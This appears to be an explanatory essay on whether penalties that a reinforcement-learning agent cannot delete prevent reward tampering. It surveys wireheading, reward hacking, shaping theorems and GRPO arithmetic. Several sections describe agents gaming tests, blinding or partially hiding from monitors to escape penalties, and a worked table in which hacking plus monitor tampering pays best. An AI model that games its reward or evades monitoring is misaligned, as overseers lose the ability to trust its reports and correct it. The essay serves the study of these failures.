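# Penalty signals an agent cannot remove, and their effect on reward tampering

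## What is a penalty signal, and what would make it impossible to remove?

A penalty signal is a negative term in the feedback that trains or steers a learning agent. Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a box across a room without breaking anything. Amodei, Olah and colleagues note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that the simplest method is to give the robot negative reward for knocking over the vase in its path. The designer cares about the vase, but the robot's training depends only on the reward it receives. If the robot found a way to block the penalty, its training would give it no further reason to steer round the vase.

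One response is to build the penalty so that the agent can neither delete nor reduce it. The agent might then behave as intended, interfere with some other part of the feedback, or continue the penalized behavior unnoticed. Which outcome to expect depends partly on what "cannot remove" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error using a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual setup. At each time step, the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the agent has seen and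 done so far. Training changes the policy to increase the reward it brings in over time.

The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with the later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its average return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) rank policies by value and count two reward functions as equivalent when both produce the same ranking.

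A penalty is a term subtracted from the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Each rock has a weight of 1, so a diamond and a rock together give a reward of 0. If the designer cut the weight to 0.1, the same pair would give 0.9, and the agent would have less reason to keep rocks out of the goal area.

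That formula doesn't show where the number comes from. In a physical machine, a camera has to record the rock, a program has to count it, and a memory register has to hold the result until the learning algorithm reads it. People often correct the program during training, too. The reward channel is everything on the path from the event to the number. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the observed reward, which comes out of the channel, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind. Even an abstract quantity like the score of a board game needs some sensor or set of transistors to compute it, as Amodei and colleagues point out, and an agent with enough freedom to act could reach that hardware.

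### Hacking the reward and tampering with the channel

Reward hacking means getting a high observed reward without doing what the designer intended. Sometimes the channel works correctly but the reward is badly specified. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and therefore makes messes to clean. Reward tampering is reward hacking done by interfering with the channel. For example, if the same robot were rewarded for seeing no mess, it could close its eyes.

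Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents opportunities for both hacking and tampering in one simulated task. An agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it had three artificial needs that grew with time, and relieving a need earned a small extra reward. Some agents hacked the reward with the channel intact by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up, because each pick-up relieved a need. In other runs, Metoyer added an action that reset the needs to zero, which is tampering because the reward program reads the needs. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it, using the same random seeds.

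Terminology varies between papers. Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into "reward gaming", which exploits a misspecified reward, and tampering, while Everitt and colleagues study only tampering. Skalse and colleagues find the line somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering, provided that the effects of tampering show up in the state of the world that the function scores. That objection is logically fair, but the distinction is useful in practice because the two problems need different fixes. A better-written reward fixes gaming, whereas Leike and colleagues look to the integrity of the software, the hardware and the human feedback behind the reward to address tampering.

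### Wireheading

An older name for this kind of interference is wireheading, and the idea goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that current in certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward, so the rat repeats whatever turns the current on. In the apparatus described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a rat with a permanent electrode sat in a box with one pedal, and each press sent a current to its brain for at most half a second. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, more or less by accident, and then five times an hour or fewer. With the electrode at a rewarding site, they pressed it 200 times an hour or more, and as much as 7,000 times an hour in one region. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept,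 and then resumed pressing.

In a later account, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds adds that some rats had 45 minutes a day to eat, and gave up food almost entirely once the box also offered stimulation. They would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning gives a generally intelligent agent an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor". *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid with one tile where the agent can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶. The agent then stops receiving any penalty that comes through those sensors, even if the designer wrote that penalty into the rules of the grid. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let small language models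 grade their own work and used the grade as the reward. When one of these models wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05.

The rat experiments also involved penalties. In one, the rat had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to get from one pedal to another. It couldn't switch off the grid or weaken the current, and could avoid the shock only by not crossing. The experimenters raised the current until the rat stopped crossing, so a strong enough penalty did work. Olds found that rats seeking brain stimulation tolerated about four times as much shock as hungry rats seeking food.

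Some electrodes also punished rats. Of the 76 electrodes Olds describes in one early study, 36 were at points where rats stimulated themselves repeatedly and 11 were at points they avoided stimulating. A rat whose electrode punished it pressed the pedal two or three times and then left it alone. The rat could not remove the electrode from its head, but it could easily avoid the penalty by not pressing the pedal.

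### Four meanings of "non-removable"

The phrase can describe any of four properties, and a designer may secure one without the others.

(a) *Protected program.* The agent cannot rewrite the code or circuit that issues the penalty.

(b) *Fixed weight.* Neither the agent's actions nor its learning can lower the factor that sets how much the penalty counts against other rewards.

(c) *Survival in training.* The penalty still affects the policy after the training algorithm has processed the scores. Some algorithms first subtract an average from every score, which cancels any penalty applied equally to all attempts.

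(d) *Unavoidability.* No behaviour lowers the penalty. The agent incurs it whatever it does.

Protection, fixed weight and survival in training all concern whether a penalty, once incurred, reaches the policy at full strength. Unavoidability concerns whether the agent's conduct affects the penalty. A designer who makes a penalty unavoidable makes it useless, because the agent receives it however it behaves.

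Suppose the designer subtracts the same amount c from the reward at every step, regardless of what the agent does. Over an endless run with discount factor γ, the discounted subtractions add up to c/(1 − γ), which is 100 points when c = 1 and γ = 0.99. This lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking does not change and the best policy before the penalty is still the best after it. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial when all policies get the same value from it, and a penalty that follows every action equally is trivial in this sense.

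Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward (the score on which the agent trains) unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, which measures what the designer wanted. Their main theorem covers all policies, including those that act partly at random, and assumes that the true reward distinguishes between some of them. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. A constant penalty is trivial in this sense, so the agent can neither exploit it nor learn from it. Adding one to a hackable proxy does not prevent hacking, because the proxy still ranks policies in the same order.

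The cancellation holds only for runs that never end or that all last equally long. In Metoyer's key-and-door task, a run can last 640 steps, while the shortest solution takes 17 steps in the median layout. A hypothetical penalty of 0.01 per step would deduct 6.40 points from an idle agent and 0.17 from an efficient one. The penalty looks unavoidable at any single step, but the agent can avoid most of the total by finishing early. In that task, the designer wants the agent to finish. Elsewhere, the quickest way to end a run might be to crash the program or get switched off, and a per-step penalty would favour those too.

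A useful penalty has to be avoidable through good behaviour, but the learner receives only a number, with no record of why it is low. Training therefore strengthens whatever the agent did to lower the penalty, whether that was behaving well or blinding a sensor.

### Four cases

In a first example, a thermostat alarm sounds when a room gets too hot, and the person in the room is the learner. If the unit sits in a locked steel case with no volume control, the person can't rewire the alarm or turn it down. They can still wear earplugs, which reduce the sound at the ear without changing it at the speaker. A penalty's weight should be measured where it acts on the learner, which here is the ear. The person can also stop the alarm by opening a window, as the designer intended, or by putting a bag of ice on the temperature sensor, which the steel case does not prevent.

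A speeding fine has a well-protected program, because no driver can repeal the statute. Its weight is less secure, because a fixed sum matters less to a driver who grows richer, even if nobody changes the amount. An employer who repays every fine comes close to cancelling it in training, because the state still issues the penalty in full but the driver loses no money. A driver can also avoid the fine, either by driving slowly or by having a number plate too muddy to read.

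Chronic pain is the closest of the four to an unavoidable penalty. Real cases often vary with rest and activity, but in the extreme case nothing the patient ordinarily does makes any difference, so the pain gives no guidance about how to move or what to stop doing. The patient cannot rewrite the nerves that produce the pain, but may be able to reduce its weight with a painkiller. The penalty is then no longer the same for every action, and its full strength becomes an incentive to take the drug. Similarly, a constant penalty would have no influence on an artificial agent's behaviour as long as no action lowered it. If one act of tampering could lower it, the penalty would work as a reward for that act alone. The worst of the designs considered here is therefore a penalty that the agent can escape only by tampering.

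The last case is a failed unit test. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. In this example, a coding agent loses a point whenever its code fails. If the agent has permission to edit the test file, the penalty lacks even the first kind of protection. Making the file read-only provides it. The penalty's weight is set in the training set-up, which the agent normally can't reach. The penalty may not survive training, though, because if every attempt at a hard problem fails, an algorithm that subtracts the average score has nothing left to learn from. The agent can avoid losing the point by writing correct code, or by writing code that recognises the particular inputs in the test and returns the expected answers. The second way is reward hacking without tampering, since every part of the channel still works as intended.

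In the alarm, fine and test examples, the designer can lock the program and fix the weight, but there is still an unintended way to lower the penalty. Locking the penalty blocks some unintended ways, but blocking all of them would also block the intended way to lower it.

### Two rival hypotheses

What a locked penalty does to an agent that could cheat is an empirical question with two plausible answers.

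On the first hypothesis, a fixed penalty blocks one way of cheating and reduces cheating overall. Deleting the penalty may have been the easiest way to cheat, and an agent that can't do this may find that doing the task honestly is its best remaining option. Amodei and colleagues suggest a similar design for agents that plan ahead. A penalty in the old reward function has no effect once the agent has replaced that function, but the designer can attach negative reward to the plan before the agent carries it out. Metoyer's experiment offers some direct support for the hypothesis. In one set of runs, each press of the reset button subtracted a penalty from the task reward, which the reset itself did not affect. A penalty of 0.01 per press hardly helped, and agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they learned it in every run.

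On the second hypothesis, making a penalty impossible to remove increases what the agent gains from other ways of avoiding it, such as hiding. Suppose an exploit is worth 3 points, honest work is worth 0, and a monitor (a program that flags suspected cheating) deducts 5 points whenever it sees the exploit. An agent that can delete the penalty without losing points keeps its 3 points, so it gains nothing more by hiding from the monitor. If the agent cannot delete the penalty and is always caught, the exploit leaves it with −2 points, so it does better to work honestly. But if it can hide, it still gets 3 points, so hiding now gains it 3 points instead of nothing. Amodei and colleagues foresee something similar with "trip wires", deliberate weak spots that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them. A capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it, and do harm in less obvious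 ways.

Metoyer's result does not show which hypothesis is right, because the agent could not press the button unseen or interfere with the charge, so the penalty could only deter it. The hypotheses predict different results only when the agent has at least two ways to escape a penalty. If the first is right, closing one of them reduces total cheating. If the second is right, the agent stops cheating by the closed route but cheats more by the open one, perhaps enough to keep the total the same.

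## Does it matter that the signal is negative?

A learning algorithm adds a penalty to the other rewards like any other number. A designer could add a constant, such as 10, to every reward so that none is negative. Whether the agent would then behave as before depends on whether it can end its own run and on which learning algorithm is used, because some algorithms discard the general level of the rewards and a few also discard the size of the penalty.

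### Adding a constant to every reward

As the first section showed, an equal penalty at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies when all runs last equally long. The same is true of an equal bonus. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering treats this result as a puzzle about pleasure and pain. If a simple learner with a fixed lifespan acts the same whether its rewards are all positive or all negative, the sign alone can't distinguish pleasure from pain.

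If the agent can end the run, the run's length T depends on the policy. Adding a constant c to every reward then adds cT to the undiscounted return, which favours long runs if c is positive and short ones if c is negative. For example, suppose an agent earns 8 points for completing a task that takes 10 steps, and loses 1 point per step. It can also stop at once for 0 points, or idle for 90 steps before doing the task.

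| Constant added to each step | Reward per step | Do the task now | Stop at once | Idle for 90 steps, then do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −92 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | +1 | 18 | 0 | 108 |

With the original step penalty, the agent does best by stopping immediately. Adding 1 to every step makes the task worth doing, but the agent can then idle first without lowering its return. Adding 2 rewards the agent for delaying. In this example, prompt completion is the best of the three choices only if each step carries a small penalty, more than 0 and less than 0.8.

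Whether ending a run is better for the agent than continuing depends on the reward it receives afterward. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual convention, in which a finished run stays in a terminal state with a reward of 0 forever. An agent that would otherwise receive only negative rewards therefore has an incentive to end the run.

Discounting adds a second asymmetry. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a reason to hurry. If the final reward is −1, these values become −0.86 and −0.84, and the agent does better by delaying it.

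### Seeking the end and putting it off

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that the sign can matter a great deal. They study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent learner that no real computer could run, and a simpler variant that already knows how its environment works. In these models, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

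They then show that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The zero follows from how the agent adds up its future rewards. A future without observations contributes nothing to the sum, so nobody has to program the zero into the agent.

An agent that knows its environment assigns death a value of 0. If all rewards are zero or more, and at least one action leads to a positive total, that action is worth more than certain death, so the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive adds up to less than zero, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one. Moving the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best, because the value of death stays at 0 while the value of everything else falls.

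A designer can prevent the reversal by putting an explicit death state into the agent's model and choosing that state's reward. Martin and colleagues suggest the reversal could also be useful, because an agent with only negative rewards might destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it became dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

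The result is less clear-cut for AIXI itself, which has to learn about its environment. An agent can't observe its own death, so every risk it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe. Along the path it actually follows, its estimate of the chance of dying tends to zero, whatever the true chance. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off the cliff in one of the paper's examples, would kill it.

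These proofs are about idealised agents, and a trained network need not match them closely. But they support the earlier warning that a per-step penalty can favour crashing or getting switched off. Neither a protected program nor a fixed weight prevents this.

When the bad outcome is the end of the game, an agent has reason to delay it. A famous example is playfun, Tom Murphy's program for playing old Nintendo games. Companion software uses a recording of a person playing to find values in the console's memory that tend to rise as the game advances. Playfun then searches for button presses that increase those values, and it doesn't learn by reinforcement. In Tetris, it placed pieces worse than chance would, perhaps because each placed piece immediately earns a few points, and it never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

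No rule subtracted points for losing. The program compared the futures it could reach and rated a paused game above a lost one. Pausing may have looked like slight progress, because some memory values, such as the position in the music, keep rising during a pause. In Tetris, playfun never resumed the game. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when it was in danger, until its search found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters.

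The pause button was an ordinary move in the game, so protecting the score from interference would not have stopped the program from using it to put off a loss. A per-step penalty that kept accumulating during the pause might have, if the total penalty for waiting exceeded that loss.

### Which added rewards leave the best policy alone?

If a designer replaces negative signals with rewards for responding well to bad events, the agent may seek out those events. The Reducing Suffering essay quotes an objection from Len Schubert, who imagines a robot that gets pleasure from treating an injured leg with care. The robot would probably try to injure itself to enjoy the treatment. Similarly, a robot rewarded for escaping injury would look for dangers to escape. Both designs reward recovery without a matching penalty for getting into trouble.

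The same mistake has occurred in practice. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal.

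Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at one end. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal, so moving forward and then back loses 2 points. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward move, the agent gains 2 points going forward and loses 1 going back, and it can repeat this forever for a net gain of 1 point each time. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every backward move, the two moves together lose 2 points again, and the agent no longer gains by repeating them.

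Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to the next state s′ the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any optimal policy for the new rewards is then optimal for the old ones, and the reverse holds too. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, and all that remains is

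γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

If the potential is 0 at the end, the remainder depends only on where the agent started, so nothing the agent does can change it. Klassen's version of the proof shows that, in any given state, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action by the same Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change. The argument applies to any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

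The theorem also explains why a constant step penalty is harmless in an endless run but harmful when the agent can stop. With γ = 0.99, giving every state a potential of 100 produces F = 99 − 100 = −1 at each step, a constant penalty of 1. If the run can end, the theorem also requires the potential to fall to 0 at the end, so the penalty on the last step should be 100 instead of 1. This equals the discounted sum of the penalties the agent would have received by continuing forever. Without the larger final penalty, the agent can reduce its total penalty by stopping early.

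In the ten-step task, an agent that stopped at once would be penalised for all ten unused steps. Stopping would then score −10 and doing the task −2. Doing the task would score 8 points more than stopping, the same gap as with no step penalty.

The theorem shows designers why some penalties fail to deter an agent. Suppose every state with a broken vase has a potential of −5, while all other states and the end of the run have a potential of 0. Without discounting, the agent loses 5 points when it breaks the vase and gets 5 points back when the run ends. Changing the potential to −500 doesn't help, because the agent then loses 500 points and gets 500 back. To change the best policy, a penalty must break the theorem's condition, and the agent must have no way to earn back the lost points.

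Many learners keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one without them that starts from different Q-values. The refundable penalty on broken vases therefore acts like lower starting Q-values in states with broken vases, which may guide early exploration.

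Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, adding any other kind of reward can make a worse policy look best. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof assumes complete transition dynamics, a restriction on the possible moves between states, and that later work needs weaker assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) considers all changes to the reward function, not only added rewards, and characterises the full set that preserves optimal policies.

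### From a penalty to a change in the policy

The results so far concern the best policy, which a real agent may never reach. Training moves it there in small steps, and the penalty has an effect only through those steps. In policy-gradient methods, the algorithm samples an action a, calculates its advantage A (the reward minus some baseline) and adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = η A ∇log π(a)

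where η is a small step size, π(a) is the probability of the action, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

The usual baseline is an average reward. Suppose four attempts at a problem score 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so the successes have an advantage of +0.5 and the failures −0.5. If the designer subtracts 5 from every attempt, the scores become −4, −5, −4 and −5 and the average falls to −4.5, but the advantages are still +0.5 and −0.5. The learner received the full penalty, but the penalty did not survive training in the sense defined in the first section.

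Dropping the baseline wouldn't give the constant penalty any influence. Averaged over everything the policy might do, a constant pushes in no direction, because the probabilities have to go on adding up to 1:

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

A constant penalty on every attempt would make individual updates noisier but would not change their average. If attempts vary in length, a penalty per step makes the longer ones less likely, because they lose more reward than the average attempt.

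Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, goes a step further. It samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all four answers in a group would earn 1 point, and a monitor deducts a penalty P from one of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − P, with a mean of 1 − P/4. The three clean answers lie P/4 above the mean and the penalised one lies 3P/4 below it. The standard deviation is √3 P/4, so P appears in both halves of the fraction and cancels. The advantages are about +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73 for every positive P, and a penalty of 100 pushes no harder than a penalty of 1. (Some software uses the other textbook formula for the standard deviation and gets +0.5 and −1.5, again whatever the size of P.)

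What does change the push is the number of penalised answers in the group.

| Penalised answers out of 4 | Advantage of each penalised answer | Advantage of each clean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 2 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | no clean answers |

The rarer a hack is within a group of answers, the more strongly the penalty discourages each answer that contains it. If every answer in the group contains the hack, the model learns nothing from the penalty.

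The size of the penalty still matters when the exploit would otherwise score higher than honest work. Suppose one answer in a group of four uses the exploit from the first section, which earns 3 points while honest work earns 0. With any penalty below 3 points, the exploit has an advantage of +1.73, the same as with no penalty. A penalty of 2, for example, still leaves it 1 point ahead. With a penalty of exactly 3, all four answers score the same and the update is zero. With any penalty above 3, whether 5 or 50, the exploit's advantage is −1.73.

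When honest answers also differ in quality, making the penalty P very large to be safe mostly weakens the training signal for the task. Consider one honest success worth 1, two honest failures worth 0, and one hack that would have scored 1 before its penalty. If P = 1, the success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If P = 10, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −9, and the advantages become +0.74 for the success, +0.49 for each failure and −1.72 for the hack. The algorithm discourages the hack about as much as in the earlier groups, but it now reinforces each failure about two-thirds as strongly as the success.

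### Where the lost probability goes

When the update makes one action less likely, the others together must become more likely, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. The penalty doesn't indicate which of them the designer would prefer.

Suppose a policy chooses hack A with probability 0.6, a different hack B with probability 0.3, and honest work with probability 0.1. Like most policies that use neural networks, it is a softmax policy. It gives each option k a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by

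π(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose first that a penalty lowers only the logit of hack A. *ExPO* (2025) shows that the remaining options then gain in proportion to their current probability. B is three times as likely as honest work, so it receives three quarters of the probability A loses. If A falls from 0.6 to 0.2, B rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and honest work from 0.1 to 0.2. Even if A's probability falls to zero, the policy still hacks 75 per cent of the time.

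An actual policy-gradient step is less favourable to honesty, because it moves the other logits too. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives this for GRPO without its usual limit on the size of updates. When the sampled option has a negative advantage, each alternative's logit rises by an amount proportional to that alternative's probability, so the likeliest alternative gets the largest boost. In the example, the logits of A, B and honest work move in the proportions −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Passing these changes through the softmax gives the first-order changes in probability, for one unit of step size times penalty:

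| Option | Probability before | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack A | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.156 |
| Hack B | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.132 |
| Honest work | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.024 |

B gains 5.5 times as much probability as honest work, or about 85 per cent of the probability lost by A. Including the updates from unpenalised samples doesn't change this split if B and honest work earn the same reward, because the average update then moves the three logits in the same proportions as the updates from penalised samples alone.

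Over many such steps the difference grows. If we follow the average update numerically, honest work rises at first, peaks at around 12 or 13 per cent, and then declines as B's lead grows. By the time A has fallen to 5 per cent, B has reached about 87 per cent and honest work has fallen to about 8 per cent, so the policy hacks more often than it did before the penalty. This happens even though B was never rewarded more than honest work and the monitor caught every use of hack A. The calculation assumes that the monitor never penalises B, which a good monitor eventually would.

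*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that when a few options share nearly all the probability, a single negative update to one of them shifts most of its lost probability to the others in that group. If a model usually hacks in one of five ways and almost never works honestly, penalizing one hack would mainly make the other four more likely.

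*ExPO* concludes from its analysis that negative updates alone won't be effective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability. If honest work had started at a probability of 0.3 and hack B at 0.1, the same arithmetic would have worked in the designer's favour. Penalties therefore help more late in training, or after training on examples of honest work, than when the model rarely tries honest work.

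One remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. Applied to the same three options, it would lower A's logit by 0.23 and raise B's by 0.09 and honesty's by 0.14. Honesty would get the largest increase, but only because it is unlikely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) objects that such a bonus lowers the probability of words the model is rightly confident about and can raise the probability of completely implausible ones.

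The three-option policy also makes the simplifying assumption that its logits are independent. A language model's outputs share parameters, so lowering the probability of one answer can also lower the probability of similar ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measures how much lowering the probability of each word in an incorrect answer reduces the likelihood of the correct answers in the group. Many of the words with the strongest effect were part of sound reasoning, such as "odd" and "prime" in a mathematics problem. Penalizing a hack that begins with several lines of honest work could cause the same problem, because a penalty on the whole answer would also apply to those lines.

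### A penalty whose weight follows a measurement

Choosing the size of a penalty in advance is difficult, since too small a figure fails to deter and too large a figure can swamp the task. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the choice with a limit. The designer defines a cost, such as the number of hacks per run, and asks for the policy with the highest reward whose average cost stays at or below a limit d. The standard method gives the cost a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the agent to maximise

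reward − λ × (cost − d)

After each round of training, the designer's program compares the measured cost Ĉ with the limit and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − d))

The penalty weight rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The step size α sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose the exploit is again worth 3 points more than honest work, each use counts as 1 toward a limit of 0.1 per run, and α = 0.5. The penalty per use starts at 0, so the agent uses the exploit in every run and the penalty rises by 0.45 per round. After seven rounds it reaches 3.15, and the exploit is worth less than honest work. If the agent then stops completely, the penalty falls by 0.05 per round until the exploit is worth more again. An agent that responds immediately to the penalty would keep it close to 3 and use the exploit in about one run in ten, so it would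 meet the limit even if the designer didn't know that the exploit was worth 3 points.

The agent can't write to the penalty weight λ, but λ depends on Ĉ, which comes from a sensor or monitor. If the agent blinds the monitor while λ is 3.15 and goes back to using the exploit in every run, Ĉ is 0. The agent immediately avoids the penalty of 3.15 points per run, and λ falls by 0.05 per round until it reaches 0 after 63 rounds. The designer's records show perfect compliance throughout. If the designer then repairs the monitor, the agent can still gain from the exploit for another seven rounds while λ rises again.

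Partial concealment works almost as well. If an agent uses the exploit in every run but hides nine out of ten uses, its recorded uses average 0.1 per run, exactly at the limit, so the penalty per recorded use doesn't change. With that penalty at 3.15, the agent loses an average of about 0.32 points each time it uses the exploit and gains 3.

In the standard algorithm, the agent trains against the current penalty weight, so its only reward for corrupting the measurement is the immediate reduction in its penalty. The later fall in the weight is a side effect. If the agent's return covered many rounds of adjustment, the falling weight would add to the gain and strengthen the incentive to tamper. With a fixed penalty of 5 points, an agent could also reduce its penalty immediately by blinding the monitor, but the penalty would still be 5 points when the designer repaired the monitor.

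## When does an agent gain by tampering with a penalty it cannot delete?

An agent gains by tampering when the penalty it escapes is larger, on average, than the loss from the tampering itself. Locking the penalty program blocks one way of escaping but leaves others open. Drawing the links between the agent's actions and its reward helps show which ones remain.

### Routes from an action to the reward

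A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else that matters, such as the position of a rock or the reading of a sensor. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

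Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to find the parts of a system that an agent could gain by influencing. In their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event then raises its observed reward. On the diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward. If no such chain runs through tampering, the agent has nothing to gain from it, however capable it becomes. A chain doesn't prove that the agent has a motive to tamper, because an arrow marks only a possible effect.

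The designer wants the agent's actions to affect the reward by changing the world, as when the agent pushes a diamond into the goal area and its reward goes up. An agent that tampers with the reward function affects the reward by changing the reward program instead. Everitt and colleagues make this possible in their rocks-and-diamonds grid by adding two floor tiles that hold the weights for rocks and diamonds. Stepping on a tile switches its weight between −1 and +1. The program initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds by mistake, and the agent can get this corrected by visiting the user's tile. But the agent earns most by avoiding the user, switching the diamond weight to +1 and collecting both kinds of object. This deletes the penalty on diamonds and avoids a correction that would have penalised rocks.

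Input tampering changes the information the reward program receives, not the program itself. The agent's action affects the sensor, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. In another version of the grid, the reward program receives a view of only four tiles near the agent and counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Special tiles let the agent add fake objects to that view, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and these stay in place as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If the program penalised rocks, the agent could avoid the penalty by covering the view with a picture of bare floor.

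Locking the reward program removes the arrow from the agent's actions to the program, so function tampering is no longer possible. The lock also has to cover the way people update the program, since the agent in the grid gained by avoiding the user. The agent's actions can still affect the reward through the sensor. The designer can't simply remove that path too, because the program needs information about the world, and the sensor that provides it is part of the world in which the agent acts.

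Input tampering is also hard to detect by inspecting the equipment, because a camera with a picture taped over its lens still accurately records whatever is in front of it. The picture changes the relationship between the camera's image and the rocks. An agent also changes that relationship when it merely turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues count only changes beyond the intended range as tampering.

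An agent that steers using the same camera as the reward program has a reason to keep the lens clear, because covering it would blind the agent too. A separate monitor removes that reason, because the agent can block the monitor's view without losing its own. Designers can shield the monitor, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will hold indefinitely against more capable agents, so they propose designs that remove the incentive to tamper. Without such a design, whether the agent tampers depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so.

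### A worked example

The following example is the author's own, with invented numbers. Honest work returns H = 4 points and a hack returns G = 10. A monitor detects an open hack with probability d = 0.5, and each detected hack costs the agent P points. The agent can change neither P nor the program that subtracts it. For a cost of c = 2 points, however, it can interfere with what the monitor sees, which blocks the penalty with probability q = 0.9. The average returns are

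honest work: H = 4

hacking openly: G − dP = 10 − 0.5P

hacking with tampering: G − c − d(1 − q)P = 8 − 0.05P

| Penalty P | Honest work | Hacking openly | Hacking with tampering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 8 | Hack openly |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 7.8 | Hack openly |
| 5 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.75 | Hack and tamper |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Hack and tamper |
| 50 | 4 | −15 | 5.5 | Hack and tamper |
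| 100 | 4 | −40 | 3 | Work honestly |

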